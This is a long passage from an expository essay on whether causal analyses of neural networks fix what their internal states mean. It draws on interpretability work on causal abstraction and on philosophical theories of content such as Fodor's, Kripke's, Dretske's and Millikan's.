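Suppose the same-or-different network receives the input 0011, in which the digits in each pair are alike. If we set h1 to 0 and h2 to 1, then a is 1, b is 0 and the output is 0.01. Under the translation, the first pair counts as "unlike" because h1 and h2 differ, the second as "alike" because h3 and h4 are equal, and the output as "different". If we give the simple model the same input and set its variable for the first pair to "unlike", its output is also "different", because the second pair is still "alike". The translation leaves out k1 to k4 because nothing in the simple model corresponds to them.

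The definition does not require M to be simple or informative. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

For trained networks, Geiger and colleagues add a step before grouping the units. They re-describe the network's states with new variables, for example by rotating the axes, and give each state its own description so that no information is lost. They say that a system implements a computation if the computation's causal model is an abstraction of the system under some permitted re-description. It is hard to decide which re-descriptions to permit.

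### Finding the first algorithm in the second circuit

The second circuit has an unused state for the first pair and another state that holds the answer. Geiger and colleagues show that a re-description can make this circuit "contain" the algorithm that judges each pair separately. It keeps the state for the first pair and replaces the answer state with a new variable:

| State for the first pair | Answer state | New variable |
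|---|---|---|
| alike | same | alike |
| alike | different | unlike |
| unlike | same | unlike |
| unlike | different | alike |

On all sixteen inputs, the new variable correctly indicates whether the second pair is alike. For example, if the first pair is alike and the answer is "same", the second pair must be alike too. The re-description loses no information, because we can recover the answer from the other two columns. Under this description, the circuit has a state for each pair and gets its answer by comparing the two states.

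It even passes the swap test. In the base input 1011, the first pair is unlike and the second is alike, so the answer is "different". We then replace the first pair's value with "alike", copied from the source input 0000. Both variables are now "alike", so when we translate back into the circuit's own states, the answer state must be "same", and the circuit outputs "same", as the simple model predicts. This works for all 256 combinations of base and source, whereas copying the original state by itself worked for only half of them.

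However, the swap succeeds because the translation computes the new answer and writes it into the state that the output copies. To hold the first pair at "unlike" whatever the input, we have to replace the component that computes the answer with one that depends only on the second pair and outputs "same" when that pair is unlike. In the first network, we only have to hold two numbers constant.

Most people would say the second circuit doesn't really use the first algorithm, but Geiger and colleagues point out that an account of explanation based purely on manipulation and control gives no reason to say so. Using the re-description, we can control the circuit and correctly answer every "what if" question we can pose in the simple model.

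### Every algorithm in every network

The second circuit is not a special case. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we permit every re-description, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as finite texts and digital images can.
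- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some hidden state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Our small network fails the second assumption because the inputs 0000 and 1111 both set all its hidden units to 0. Large networks have more room to give different inputs different hidden activations. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly do this, if we ignore rounding.

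The proof relies on our freedom to choose the translation. Since every input has its own hidden state, we can choose new variables that each identify the whole input. A swap then combines a variable from the source with variables from the base, usually giving a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. The translation has to turn this combination back into some hidden state, and we can choose one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused hidden states, because there are more real numbers than inputs in any list. The translation is in effect a huge lookup table for swaps, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of "extreme overfitting".

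A proof that such translations exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as translations. They began with a larger same-or-different task, in which each item is a list of four numbers. Linear translations matched the pair-by-pair algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but more flexible translations matched it almost perfectly in every layer. On a network with random weights, which could not do the task, the most complex translation still achieved a match of over 80%.

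They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The simple algorithm stores whether the giver is the person named first or second, then outputs the other name. The models had between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. But with a complex enough translation, they found an almost perfect match to the algorithm in untrained models of every size.

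Other translations were harder to learn. Under every kind of translation, the algorithm that stores the first item before making any comparisons matched the network on only about 50% of swaps, no better than chance. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translations were not powerful enough, since the hidden states do seem to contain the first item. In the language models, translations also failed on names missing from the examples used to train the translations. Multi-layered reversible networks did learn a translation for the pair-by-pair algorithm, so Geiger and colleagues go too far when they take these experiments to show that even such networks could not learn the translations.

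Given the theorem, the earlier experiment with rotations favours the pair-by-pair algorithm over the one that stores the first item, but only if rotations are the right kind of translation to allow. Neuroscientists face the same choice of translations when they match brain activity with computational models, and they also commonly use linear ones.

### Allowing only linear translations

Most researchers allow only linear re-descriptions, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama adds, still searches for variables this way. One reason is that the next layer also begins with weighted sums, so it can easily use a variable stored in this form.

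The restriction excludes the re-description of the second circuit. In a linear swap, the change to the base state depends only on the difference between source and base. Copying the first pair's state from 0001 into 1011 should change the answer from "different" to "same", and copying it from 0000 into 1001 should change it from "same" to "different". But the source differs from the base in the same way in both cases, because only the state for the first pair differs. A linear swap would move the answer state in the same direction both times, so it must fail in at least one case.

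Some experimental evidence also supports the restriction to linear translations. In the language model with 410 million weights, the match under linear translations improved roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most complex translation matched almost perfectly throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot formally justify the restriction. Linear translations sometimes matched the algorithm better than the model performed the task, so they too may partly learn the task themselves.

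A purely linear search may miss real variables. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks used the direction of an activity pattern to encode a symbol and the pattern's size to encode the symbol's position, so no fixed direction stood for a position. This may be a minor problem in practice, because Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

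The restriction can also be too weak. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose its value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another part of the hidden state is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. "Man" then gives (−2, −1) and "woman" gives (2, −1). Each state can also be described by the sum of its two numbers and by the first number minus the second. For "man", the sum is −3 and the difference is −1. For "woman", the sum is 1. If we copy the sum for "woman" into the run with "man", the sum becomes 1 while the difference stays at −1, so the original numbers must now be 0 and 1. The second number now means "plural", so the model continues "The man next to the counter"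 with "are". The swap makes it look as if the model chooses the verb by gender, although nothing in the model uses the gender unit.

Something similar happened in a real model. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it plausibly has a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear translation could. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that this translation used, and the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model probably doesn't need those dimensions to carry, although models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The researchers exposed this misleading match by looking beyond the swaps, using a further causal test of what the model uses when it runs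 normally.

### Natural parts and independent contents

One could instead require the variables to be natural parts of the network. The answer state in the second circuit is a real component, but the new variable for the second pair isn't. However, if only single units count as natural, the requirement also rules out the trained network that matched the pair-by-pair algorithm after a rotation. It is also unclear why units should be special, since on a chip they are only stored numbers.

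A better version of this reply counts something as a part if later layers respond to it when the network runs normally. This allows directions as well as units, and it excludes the gender unit and the unused state in the second circuit. It also considers how the network normally reaches its answer, which successful swaps alone don't reveal. These are still causal facts, but they are difficult to state precisely. Sutter and colleagues admit that it is hard to define what it means for two directions in a deep network to operate independently.

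Another approach is to settle first what the states are about, in line with Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". If we had an independent theory on which the second circuit's answer state is about all four items together, we could reject a description that turns it into a state about the second pair. Such a theory would add something to the bare causal facts, such as the system's history. But it can't derive a state's content from its causal role, as many philosophers do, because the role depends on the description. In the re-described circuit, the new variable has the causal role of a state about the second pair. A theory based on causal roles would therefore imply that the re-described circuit also represents the second pair, unless the theory already restricted the permitted descriptions.

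### Preferring the description that predicts

Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition of implementation but deny that every implementation explains what a system does. We rarely want to understand a system's behavior only on inputs we have already tested. They therefore prefer descriptions that also predict what it will do with new inputs or after further training.

The first network gets the whole-number input 0, 1, 0, 2 right, and the second circuit gets it wrong. In the network, h3 and h4 differ, so the translation correctly classifies the second pair as unlike. In the circuit, the first pair is unlike and the answer is "different", so the re-description wrongly labels the second pair as alike. A translation we fixed on the original sixteen inputs therefore still works for the network but not for the circuit. Language models provide similar evidence. Geiger and colleagues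 cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear translations to predict how models would do on variants of a task, for example when a price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

The theorem can also be applied to the larger set of inputs, for any network that solves the larger task. But building the translation it provides requires already having the answers for all those inputs, so the translation predicts nothing. To test prediction, researchers must fix a translation on some inputs and then use it unchanged on others. A lookup table for swaps cannot be used this way because it has no entries for the new cases.

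The description that best predicts a network's behaviour is not always the one we would expect. The first network wrongly answers "different" for 0, 1, 0, 200, because the difference within one pair is more than 199 times the difference within the other. But we could also describe this as the network's rule for answering "different". The rule fits the network on every input, so under it the network never makes a mistake. Geiger and colleagues recognise this as a general problem for misrepresentation, because any model on which a system sometimes errs competes with another that counts the same responses as correct. They suggest that the simpler model may predict better overall, or that a larger system may treat some responses as errors and correct them. Neither suggestion helps here, since the 199 rule is short and nothing corrects the network. We call the answer a mistake because of the task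 the network was built for, and no experiment on its present states would reveal that task.

Geiger and colleagues also say that claims about representation are tied to what we want to explain. On their view, someone who cares only about the sixteen original inputs has no reason to prefer one description of the second circuit to the other. Whether the circuit represents the second pair therefore seems to be partly our choice. We choose which new inputs to ask about, but we don't choose whether a translation fixed beforehand will predict the answers.

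Anyone who wants representation to be fully objective can judge it by the system's success with new inputs rather than by our success in predicting the system. Nicholas Shea argued in 2007 that we are justified in attributing representations only when they play a central part in how a system generalises. A child who has learned the task with shapes and then sees arrows has to deal with them whether or not a psychologist is trying to predict the result. But on this view, we could not justify attributing any representations to a network that only ever receives inputs from its training examples, even if it judged each pair and compared the results, because it has nothing to generalise to.

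## Why causes alone may not fix what a state is about

When the same-or-different network answers on 0, 1, 0, 200, it could be making a mistake or correctly following the 199 rule. Philosophers knew this kind of problem long before anyone looked for algorithms in networks. It arises for any attempt to explain in purely causal terms how a state can be about something. A sceptic can use it to defend premise 2 of the original argument, that nothing in a causal mapping has meaning. Hidden states may meet Harding's conditions on information and use, but if causes never settle what a state is about, they also never settle when it is wrong.

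### Cows, and horses on dark nights

On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the appeal of this idea with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Resemblance can't explain this, since the photograph looks equally like both twins.

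If a state is about whatever causes it, mistakes are hard to explain. Suppose that cows regularly cause a certain state in someone's brain, and that on a dark night a horse causes the same state. We would like to say that this person has mistaken a horse for a cow. But on this theory the state is about cows or horses on dark nights, so the person was right. The same reasoning would rule out every other mistake. This is called the disjunction problem, because "cow or horse on a dark night" is a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or". The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the problem famous in the 1980s. He wanted a causal theory that solves it, and he published his first attempt in *Psychosemantics* (1987).

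In one sense of "mean", smoke means fire and a child's spots mean measles. Nothing can mean something false in this sense, because spots with another cause never meant measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. A causal theory of thought has to explain how relations like the one between smoke and fire can give rise to states that can be false.

Causes also differ in how far they are from the state. A cow causes the thought of a cow through reflected light, an image on the retina and activity in the optic nerve, and each of these also causes the thought. Philosophers ask which of these causes the thought is about, and call this the distance or distality problem. For a state in an image-recognition network, the candidates include the cow, the light, the pixels and the activity of the early layers. By some causal measures, the pixels are a better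 candidate than the cow, because a cow can affect the network only through pixels, while the same pixels would have the same effect without a cow.

The causal chain is longer for a language model. The state of Texas affected what people wrote, their writing contained the word "Texas", and a program turned that word into numbers. Claude's Texas activity could be about any of these links, and swapping it for California activity didn't show which one.

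### A damaged network

We can see the disjunction problem by changing one weight in the same-or-different network. If the weight from x1 to h1 drops from 1 to 0, h1 computes ReLU(−x2), which is 0 whether x2 is 0 or 1. The sum a, which used to be 1 for both unlike pairs, is now 1 only for (0, 1).

| First pair | a before the damage | a after the damage | If a = 0 means "alike" and a = 1 means "unlike" | If a = 0 means "anything but (0, 1)" and a = 1 means "(0, 1)" |
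|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0 | true | true |
| 1 1 | 0 | 0 | true | true |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 | false | true |
| 0 1 | 1 | 1 | true | true |

The network now gives the wrong answer for the four inputs that begin with 1, 0. It answers "same" for 1000 and 1011, where the relations differ, and "different" for 1001 and 1010, where they are the same. If a = 0 means "alike", we can explain these errors as the network misrepresenting the pair (1, 0). If a = 0 means "anything but (0, 1)", the network represents every pair correctly but is now doing a different task. People who disagree about which description is right can still agree about every weight, activation and effect of changing them.

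The tests from earlier sections support the description without errors. Over the sixteen inputs, a carries only 0.31 bits about whether the first pair matches, but 0.81 bits about whether it is (0, 1), which is the maximum possible. We can also repeat the 256 swaps that copy h1 and h2 from a source input into a base input. The results agree with the simple model that computes whether each pair matches on only 192 swaps, because the network goes wrong whenever the source begins with 1, 0. They agree on all 256 if we replace the model's first variable with one for whether the first pair is (0, 1).

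Even if we choose the description that best predicts new cases, the state is never false. Suppose the items can be any whole numbers from 0 upwards. Then a is 0 exactly when the second item is no larger than the first. This description correctly predicts that (5, 3) will give 0 and (3, 5) will not, whereas "anything but (0, 1)" wrongly predicts 0 for (3, 5).

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, describe a more realistic case. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs may have learned to respond to wrinkles and long ear lobes. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", we say it has made a mistake. They argue that it made no mistake from its own perspective, because it correctly indicated wrinkles.

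Our network may be damaged, with states that still mean what they meant before, but the network's present causes alone don't establish this. Someone could have built a physically identical network, with the weight set to 0 on purpose, to detect the pair (0, 1).

### What agreement between networks shows

If many networks with different training develop the same inner structure, one might think they have all found the structure of the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and texts are like shadows of the same world, and larger models trained on more of them supposedly recover more of that world.

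Huh and colleagues define a representation as any function that assigns a list of numbers to each input. They compare two models by checking which inputs each model places close together. For a picture of a cow and its caption, one can list the ten pictures nearest to the picture in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption in a language model. If four of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the overlap is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had higher overlap with one another. On captioned pictures from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better also had higher overlap with vision models, although they were trained on text alone.

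Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that chance inflates many such scores, especially for larger models. Measures that compare all distances at once give higher scores to models with longer lists of numbers, even when the lists are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and the highest of 576 scores can be quite high by chance. To measure the effect of chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that pictures and captions no longer matched, then repeated the whole procedure.

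After this correction, the results depended on the measure. For one common measure of overall structure, the correlation between the score and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on that measure, since with 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours for each, two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

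Researchers still disagree about the measurements. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead. They therefore regard convergence in overall structure as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but asks what the models are converging towards.

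Even perfect agreement would not answer that question. A hundred copies of our damaged network would agree completely on which pairs are near which, but this would not help decide whether a = 0 means "alike" or "anything but (0, 1)". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Fodor's problem to make this objection to the Platonic hypothesis. A measure of how similarly two systems respond cannot explain why a state has one content instead of another, or distinguish an error from a correct response to something else. The evidence is therefore compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that models align but calls the Platonic interpretation "unmotivated", partly because what Huh and colleagues mean by a statistical model of reality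 is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

Agreement between vision and language models may help a little with the distance problem. A language model trained only on text and a vision model trained only on pictures have no type of input in common. If both place cows near horses and far from bridges, the structure they share probably comes from something that affects both pictures and texts. Cows affect both, but so do the habits of the people who photograph and write about them.

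### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave a more radical version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have misunderstood your own past use of "plus", and that you always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5 to stay faithful to what you meant.

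The suggestion is absurd, but Kripke asks which fact about you makes it false. Your past answers fit both functions. If you say that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, because you have only ever counted finitely many heaps.

One reply is that you were disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked. Kripke objects that your dispositions are finite too, because most numbers are too long for you to take in before you die. They also include mistakes. Someone who often forgets to carry is disposed to give 35 for 18 + 27. We say that this person means addition and gets it wrong, but the dispositions fit equally well with a different function whose value for 18 and 27 is 35. Setting the wrong answers aside as mistakes assumes that the person meant addition, which is what we were supposed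 to explain. Kripke adds that what you mean by "plus" determines what you should answer, whereas a disposition only determines what you will answer.

Kripke considers whether a machine could supply the missing fact, since an adding machine seems to embody the rule. He replies that a physical machine also handles only finitely many numbers, and that its gears can slip or its wires melt. Whether the resulting answers are errors depends on the program the designer had in mind, not on the physical machine alone, because a designer could have intended to make use of the slipping gears.

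A circuit that stores numbers in eight binary digits can hold values from 0 to 255. If it adds 200 and 100 and drops the digit that doesn't fit, the result is 300 − 256, or 44. An accountant would call this a serious error, but a programmer who wants numbers to start again at 0 after 255 would call it correct. A complete description of the circuit's algorithm leaves open whether it is doing ordinary addition incorrectly or the programmer's kind of addition correctly.

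Researchers have since found methods of addition inside trained networks, such as the rotations around a circle that small transformers use to add modulo 113. These discoveries help with part of the problem. Suppose we found that a language model adds long numbers column by column, with the same carrying routine every time, and that no part of it checks whether a number is 57 or more. We could then predict with some confidence that it will answer 125 to 68 + 57, even if it has never seen that sum. The sceptic's quus hypothesis would predict the model's behaviour poorly, and we could not have learned this from a list of its past answers.

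But Kripke's question was about which answer would be correct. If the model drops a carry and answers 115, researchers may find the cause of that too, and it will be as much a part of the mechanism as the carrying routine. Llama gets a few two-digit sums wrong. If we describe it as adding, we treat these answers as errors, although another function fits all of its answers. The transformer with the circles doesn't help, because it can receive only the numbers from 0 to 112. Nothing in it could show whether its method is the start of a rule that continues in the usual way for larger numbers or one that gives 5.

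A defender of algorithms could say that errors come from interference with an otherwise simple mechanism. If we restore the weight from x1 to h1 to 1, our damaged network compares all pairs correctly. But we could instead set the matching weight from x3 to h3 to 0 as well. The network would then correctly indicate, for all sixteen inputs, whether both pairs are (0, 1) or neither is. Each change affects one weight and produces a network that does a simple task without errors. We have to know what the network was for to call the first change a repair and the second further damage.

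The philosopher David Lewis suggested a different answer, that some properties are objectively more natural than others and are therefore better candidates for what people mean. Addition is more natural than quus, so this may work in that case. It is less helpful when both candidates are fairly simple, such as "the items are alike" and "the second item is not larger".

Kripke's argument was originally about a person, so it applies to people as much as to machines. Anyone who uses it to show that a network's states have no determinate content has to explain why a human brain's states do, when its dispositions are also finite and faulty. Kripke's own response, which he took from Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact about the individual that settles what they mean. Instead, we count people as meaning addition when their answers agree well enough with those of others who add. Neurons aren't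 part of this standard, so it doesn't exclude networks merely because of what they are made of.

### Causes and reasons

Some philosophers think all these theories are mistaken about where meaning comes from. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing their state in what he called the space of reasons, not describing it causally. In this space, people justify what they say and ask others to do the same. John McDowell extended this idea to experience in *Mind and World* (1994). He argued that if the world merely causes someone to hold a belief, that may excuse the belief, as a shove excuses someone for stepping on your foot, but it cannot justify it.

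Robert Brandom gives the example of a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it doesn't treat its remark as a reason to accept that the thing is coloured, or to reject the claim that it is green all over. On Brandom's view, the words have meaning for a speaker who commits to these consequences and can be asked to defend the claim.

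This view offers a new way to explain why it is a mistake to call a horse a "cow" on a dark night. Someone who does this and then sees the animal more clearly will withdraw the remark, and accepts that the better view is a reason to withdraw it. If "cow" had meant "cow or horse on a dark night", there would have been nothing to withdraw. Our small network is like the parrot, since its answer has no consequences for anything else it does. A language model, by contrast, can usually state that red things are coloured and that a thing that is red all over isn't green, and it can withdraw a claim when someone points out a mistake.

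Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to responding to reasons or only to more causes that look like reasoning, and causal facts alone may not settle the question. A person's habit of inferring "coloured" from "red" is also a disposition, so Kripke can ask which of that person's inferences are correct and which are mistakes. Brandom answers that members of a community establish what is correct through their practices of holding one another to account.

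The distinction between causes and reasons doesn't support premise 2 in its general form. A judge's spoken ruling is a series of sound waves with physical causes, and it is also a conclusion that the judge can defend. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for acting can itself be a cause of the action. McDowell holds that human beings are part of nature and that they learn to respond to reasons through their upbringing. If they are right, a system may have reasons even though a causal description of it omits them.

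### Replies from the causal side

Defenders of causal theories try to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that merely trigger it. In 1977, Dennis Stampe proposed that only causes under normal conditions count. A tree usually adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a very bad year may leave no ring. Likewise, a state means "cow" if only cows would cause it in good light, at close range and with a clear view. One could similarly answer Kripke that you mean addition if you would give the sum under ideal conditions, with unlimited time, memory and attention.

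The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to the view that a state means whatever causes it in ideal conditions, such as good light. Images on the retina also cause the state in good light, so the distance problem remains. The state might also mean "cow in good light" instead of "cow". Even if it does mean "cow" in good light, the theory has to explain why it keeps this meaning in the dark, when horses cause it too. Kripke objects that nobody knows what a person with an unlimited brain would say. Defining ideal conditions as those in which people give the answers that fit what they mean makes the theory circular. *Naturalizing Content* argues that an information-based theory of meaning is unlikely to explain meaning in physical terms.

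Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, doesn't appeal to ideal conditions. Horses on dark nights cause the "cow" state only because they look like cows and cows cause it, so if cows stopped causing the state, these horses would too. But cows would still cause it if horses stopped, for example because the person learned to tell them apart. The link from horses to the state depends on the link from cows, and not the other way round, so the state means "cow". Fodor adds that this dependence has to hold now, not just in the past. Otherwise, a dog's salivation would count as a thought about food, because after enough training a bell makes the dog salivate only because food once did.

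The theory would be attractive for networks because researchers can break causal links and see which others break with them. In our damaged network, we can test whether (1, 0) produces a = 0 only because matching pairs do. If we restore the weight from x1 to h1, (1, 0) no longer produces 0, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) still do. Fodor's theory requires this, but it also requires (1, 0) to stop producing 0 when the matching pairs stop. If we instead add 0.5 to the sum that enters h2, the matching pairs give a = 0.5, but (1, 0) still gives 0. The dependence that would make the state mean "alike" therefore isn't there. Fodor could say that only some ways of breaking a link count, but he would have to choose them without relying on what the state means.

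Critics raise a similar objection about brains. The state is a chemical event in some neurons, and a well-placed electrode could cause it whether or not cows do. Fodor's theory also requires that horses can cause this event only because cows can, and it is puzzling why that would be so. The obvious explanation is that the person mistakes the horse for a cow, but this already assumes that the state means "cow". The distance problem also returns. If cows caused the state only through one kind of visual image, breaking the link from the image to the state would also break the link from cows to the state. Changing how cows look would break only the link from cows, so on Fodor's theory the state would be about the image.

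In 1999, Robert Rupert suggested a theory that uses only what has actually happened to a person. On this theory, a mental term for a natural kind, such as tigers, refers to the kind that triggers it on the largest share of encounters. Horses trigger the "cow" state only on dark nights, while cows trigger it in most conditions, so the state means "cow". But a child who hears "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may think of a pig more reliably than when looking at a real one. Pairs of digits aren't natural kinds, but if we apply the theory to our network anyway, it again favours the description without errors, because (0, 1) produces a = 1 every time and unlike pairs produce it half the time.

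Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose that a state can be wrong only for a system that can discover the error itself. They built a small network with units for "salt" and "sugar" and further units that become active when an expectation fails. If the network infers salt from a white substance but then does not taste salt, these units suppress the "salt" unit. Errors therefore have a causal role inside this network that they lack in the damaged network and the age classifier. But a substitute that looks and tastes like salt would pass every test the network has. We could say that the "salt" unit is wrong about the substitute, or that it means "anything white and salty" and is correct. The disjunction problem therefore remains for errors that the system cannot detect.

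To solve this problem, Fred Dretske suggested in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that a state acquires its content while the system is learning, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things cause it. For example, a child learns "cow" from cows in daylight. After that, the content is fixed, so if a horse causes the same state on a dark night, the child falsely thinks it is a cow.

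Fodor replied that nobody can say when a child's learning ends, since children use words correctly and incorrectly for years and may never stop learning. This objection is weaker for a network, because its weights usually stop changing on a definite date. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if the child had met a horse on a dark night during the learning period, the horse would have caused the state then too. So the child may have learned "cow or horse on a dark night", even without ever meeting such a horse during that period.

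Suppose our network acquired its faulty weight in training because the first pair in its examples was never (1, 0). On all the other pairs, "alike" and "anything but (0, 1)" apply to the same cases, so the examples don't determine which of the two the state represents. Dretske could say that a teacher would have corrected the network if (1, 0) had come up. But then the content depends on what the teacher would count as correct, and critics object that this explains the state's meaning by someone else's intentions.

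In machine learning, a program makes the corrections, so nobody has to intend them at that moment. For our network, somebody still had to choose which answers count as right. For a language model, the training text supplies the answers. The training program would correct a model for predicting "Sacramento" where the text correctly has "Austin", but also for predicting "Austin" where the text wrongly has "Sacramento".

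## What else might fix what a state is about

A complete record of the corrections a training program makes covers only causes, and it doesn't settle whether a language model's states are about a city or about a word. Several theories try to settle such questions by adding to the present causal facts. They appeal to what a state was selected to do, a structure it shares with part of the world, its place among other states, or the system's links with a community of speakers. Other views hold that the only question is which description serves an interpreter best.

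### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. We say its function is to pump because pumping, unlike the noise, kept earlier animals alive and so explains why animals still have hearts. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has that function, which is why we can say it is failing.

Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), used functions of this sort to explain content. On teleosemantic theories like theirs, a state's content depends on the function that evolution, learning or design gave it, and the state misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. On Dretske's new theory, a state comes to mean "cow" because it indicates cows and, for that reason, learning gave it control over the child's behaviour. He no longer relied on a teacher who keeps the wrong causes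 away while the child learns.

Training could give functions to the states of the same-or-different network in this way. Suppose the weight w from x1 to h1 starts at 0.5, and all the other weights already have their final values. The target output is 0.01 for "different" and 0 for "same". On the inputs 1000 and 1011, a equals w and b is 0, so the output is w − 0.99w, or 0.005. This is too low, so training raises w. On the other fourteen inputs, a small change in w doesn't change the output. So w ends up at 1 because it makes a indicate that the two items are unlike when the first pair is (1, 0).

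If w later drops to 0, a no longer does what training selected it to do. According to teleosemantics, a = 0 still means "alike", so the damaged network misrepresents the pair (1, 0). A physically identical network that somebody built to detect (0, 1) makes no mistake about that pair, because its history is different.

The best-known test case for these theories is the frog. Certain cells in a frog's eye respond to small dark moving things, and the frog snaps its tongue at whatever sets them off. In a pond this is usually a fly, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet thrown past it. The frog has made a mistake about the pellet if its state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". Fodor objected that natural selection doesn't determine which of these the state means. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were flies, so either description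 of what frogs snapped at explains why they survived.

A distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober helps to answer Fodor. In a toy where balls fall through holes of decreasing size, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since big green balls would stay at the top. Similarly, snapping at flies helped frogs to survive because flies are nutritious, and dark specks without food in them would not have helped. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains Nicholas Shea's version of this reply. Catching flies or nutritious objects stabilised the frog's habit, so the frog fails when it catches something else.

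Millikan reaches a similar answer by looking at what uses the state. Snapping and swallowing feed the frog only if food is there, so she takes the state to mean something like "frog food". Karen Neander looks instead at the job of the visual system. She agrees that it helps feed the frog, but points out that it does so by detecting small dark moving things, and she takes the state to be about those. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. So people can agree about why frogs survived and still disagree about which part's job determines what the state is about.

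Fodor's problem can also arise for our network, because training examples that never begin with (1, 0) fit "anything but (0, 1)" as well as "alike". A defender of teleosemantics could appeal to where the right answers came from. Perhaps a program compared the two items in each pair, and training rewarded certain answers because of that comparison. But another program could have produced the same answers for these examples by checking whether the first pair was (0, 1). On this view, two networks could go through identical changes in training and still differ in what their states mean.

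Donald Davidson raised a more extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks exactly as Davidson does, but nothing in him was ever selected or learned. On classical teleosemantics, Swampman's states are about nothing. Millikan accepted this result, but many people find it hard to believe.

A neural network would be like Swampman if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained language model. An ordinary copy of a network is different, because people copy the weights for what training achieved. Landau and Keren think that Shea's theory makes the Swampman problem less serious for AI. Shea lets functions come from learning through feedback and from contributing to a system's own survival, as well as from natural selection. On his view, Swampman has no settled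 contents at first but acquires them as he deals with his surroundings and learns from the results. A chance duplicate of a language model would have less chance to do this if its weights never changed, but it might still acquire functions if a company kept it running because its answers were good.

Critics also object that content fixed by the past cannot affect what a state does now. The damaged network and its purpose-built twin give the same outputs whatever their histories. Dretske replied by distinguishing what triggers an event from what set up the connection between trigger and event. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, but the button rings a bell instead of switching on a light because an electrician wired it that way. Similarly, training connected *a* to the output as it did because *a* indicated mismatches. Content therefore helps explain how the network came to be connected,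 but it is not an extra cause of the network's current outputs.

### Whether training makes states about words or about the world

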